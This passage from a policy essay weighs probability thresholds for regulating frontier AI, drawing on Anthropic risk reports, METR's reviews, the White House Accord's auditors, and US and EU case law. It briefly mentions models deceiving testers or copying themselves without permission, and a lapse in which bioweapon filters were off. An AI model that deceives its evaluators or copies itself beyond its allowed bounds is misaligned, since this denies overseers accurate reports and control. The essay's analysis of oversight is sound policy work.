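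The regulator should punish false inputs and hidden results, not estimates that turn out to be wrong. Even these penalties could discourage companies from disclosing their mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report disclosing that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A risk model that assumed the filters failed one time in 1,000 would have understated the failure rate for those chats by a factor of 1,000. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing so much that it didn't have to. A developer that expected a fine for each such admission would have reason to disclose less, so the law might reduce penalties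 for lapses that a company reports itself.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outsiders have examined the same August report unusually closely. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above two seemed plausible.

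METR, which saw the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold.

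The public wording was literally consistent with a figure of 1.97, so this kind of understatement is hard to punish. But it made the figure seem further below the threshold than the evidence supported. Speed of progress is also much easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. If an evaluator and a company can reasonably disagree about whether 1.97 is under 2, they could disagree about almost any estimate near a limit of 1 in 10,000.

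On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the securities filing, in which the company bases this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on current models. A day earlier, the company had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But a regulator would want to read the filings as well as the safety reports, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.

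METR had found a plainer error in an earlier edition, Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk anyway. METR thought the report's evidence didn't support its conclusion, but still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports that the model had automated a key field. An auditor asked only whether the conclusion was acceptable would have approved the report without mentioning the weak argument.

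Access differed between the reviews. For an October review of another section of the August report, the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses these terms and states that Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the November work, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company and could tell readers when a redaction mattered. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic.

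Even then, METR depended on the company's goodwill. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

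Outside reviewers can therefore find errors that the public would miss, and a company may let them publish their findings. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. A regulator would need a legal right to the documents and a way to show confidential evidence to a judge without making it public.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The US government has started to ask for outside audits but does not require them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

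In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

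The auditors will examine companies' controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that these controls should keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor can check whether a company has such a control and whether it works in a test. None of the commitments includes estimating the probability that the control fails, so the audits won't produce an estimate to compare with a limit.

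The companies also hire their auditors a month before the standards have to exist, which is an odd order. They choose and presumably pay the auditors, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they follow accounting standards that others wrote and can lose their licences for ignoring them.

The Accord could still be a useful start. The White House is considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the auditors will already know the companies' systems, and Congress could add what the Accord lacks: a public standard, a right of access, a deadline and a duty to report to the government.

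### What an American court would ask

A developer that loses its licence because of a risk estimate will probably sue. A US court would normally review the agency's decision rather than make its own estimate. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means checking whether the agency considered the important evidence and gave reasons that support its conclusion. After a formal hearing, and under some other laws, the agency needs "substantial evidence", meaning as much as a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

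This makes premise 1 of the argument against thresholds less demanding than it sounds. A regulator's finding has to survive challenge, but it can do so even if the regulator can't prove it correct. If competent teams' estimates of a developer's risk ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10, the regulator might win by explaining why it trusted some teams more than others. Its case would be much weaker if it had chosen a formula for combining the estimates after seeing them.

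In 1977 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decided to lower the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA assumed that no level was safe. It did not estimate how many workers the old limit would kill. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. The fifth, William Rehnquist, thought Congress had unlawfully left a basic policy choice to the agency.

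The four justices wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from inhaling petrol vapour significant. They said the requirement to show a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and OSHA could use conservative assumptions as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a risk assessment.

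An AI regulator under a similar law would need at least a rough estimate, and could choose a pessimistic one if reputable scientists supported it. Developers would argue that a scientist's p(doom) is an opinion rather than scientific evidence. The benzene limit was also easier to enforce than a probability threshold would be, because OSHA had to defend its estimate only once, when it set the limit, and inspectors could then measure benzene in the air. If the limit is itself a probability, the regulator has to defend an estimate every time it accuses a developer. Congress could remove part of the difficulty by writing the acceptable probability into the law, because a court would then have no reason to ask whether a higher risk was significant.

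Courts defer more to agencies when the science is unsettled. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste sealed in a permanent underground store would release nothing harmful. No such store existed, and environmental groups argued that the NRC was ignoring serious uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The NRC had discussed the uncertainty openly and balanced its optimism with pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. For example, it assumed that all the gases in the spent fuel would escape before sealing.

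The justices said that a court reviewing a prediction "at the frontiers of science" must generally be at its most deferential. That would help an AI regulator that explained a cautious estimate, but it would equally help one that assumed a negligible risk of losing control and approved every model, so deference would not necessarily protect the public. Congress can also remove that deference, as Anthropic's draft bill would have done by requiring the court to decide every question without it.

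**Terrorism at a nuclear plant.** In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the agency made an argument much like premise 3. A power company wanted to store used nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a local group asked the NRC to consider how a terrorist attack would affect the environment. The NRC refused, partly on the grounds that an attack was speculative and nobody could quantify the risk.

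A federal appeals court rejected the NRC's refusal. It held that an agency can analyse an unlikely event with terrible consequences without a precise probability, and noted that the NRC was already putting great effort into defending plants against terrorists. So an American agency may not be able to ignore AI-assisted terrorism just because it can't put a probability on it. But the law in the case required the agency only to study environmental effects before deciding. The NRC's staff then studied an attack and found no significant impact, and the NRC won when the group sued again in 2011. Another appeals court had meanwhile sided with the NRC in a similar case. A duty to consider a risk is also much weaker than a limit on it, because a regulator could satisfy the court by describing the danger carefully and then approving the model.

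Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although they can give weight to an agency's expertise.

The decision did not change how courts review findings of fact, so they could still defer to a regulator on how likely a model is to help a terrorist. They would defer much less on what counts as a "catastrophe", or on whether a law against "unreasonable risk" lets the regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000. If Congress wants an agency to choose the number, it should say so clearly. The justices accepted that a law can give an agency discretion within boundaries, and courts then check that the agency has stayed inside them.

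### Fair notice

A court could accept a regulator's evidence and still overturn the fine. Under the US Constitution, the government can't punish people for breaking a rule they had no fair way of understanding beforehand. In *General Electric Co. v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its rules on disposing of toxic chemicals but threw out a $25,000 fine, because the company could not have known that the agency read the rules that way.

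If a regulator publishes only a limit of 1 in 10,000, developers know the number but not how the regulator will calculate their risk. Suppose a developer uses a reputable method in 2027, gets 1 in 20,000 and releases its model. In 2028 the regulator adopts a different method and gets 1 in 2,000. A court might well let the regulator order the model off the market from then on, since that protects the public from a future risk. A fine for the 2027 release would be much harder to defend, because the developer had no notice of the new method at the time.

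An official method fixed in advance would largely solve this problem, as long as the regulator applied each revision only to later conduct. Fines might also require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury when the financial regulator seeks to fine them for securities fraud. If the same reasoning covered developers accused of lying about a risk, jurors would have to decide whether a company had misled the regulator. They could do that fairly easily if the company had hidden a test result, but not if it had chosen the lower end of five defensible ranges.

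### The precautionary principle in Europe

EU law gives a regulator more room to act before the evidence is complete. Farmers used to feed healthy animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU's member governments, acting through the Council, banned this use because they feared resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people. An expert committee advising the EU had concluded there was no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, sued.

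In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. The court held that the precautionary principle lets public authorities act before anyone has fully shown that a risk is real or how serious it is. Authorities may also decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and judges should intervene only if the authorities make an obvious error or exceed their powers. But authorities need a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow, and can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They may reject their own experts' advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

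On this reasoning, the EU could restrict an AI model without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Laboratory evidence that the model helped novices grow a dangerous virus would probably be enough, even if scientists disputed how much the model increased the risk of an attack. If the concern were loss of control, a developer would argue that the danger was hypothetical, and the regulator would have to answer with evidence, such as cases of models deceiving their testers or copying themselves without permission.

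A probability threshold could make the EU regulator's case harder. If the law allowed the regulator to act on serious scientific evidence of danger, it would have to defend that evidence. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would also require it to show that the risk exceeded that number, which the developer could dispute while accepting all the evidence.
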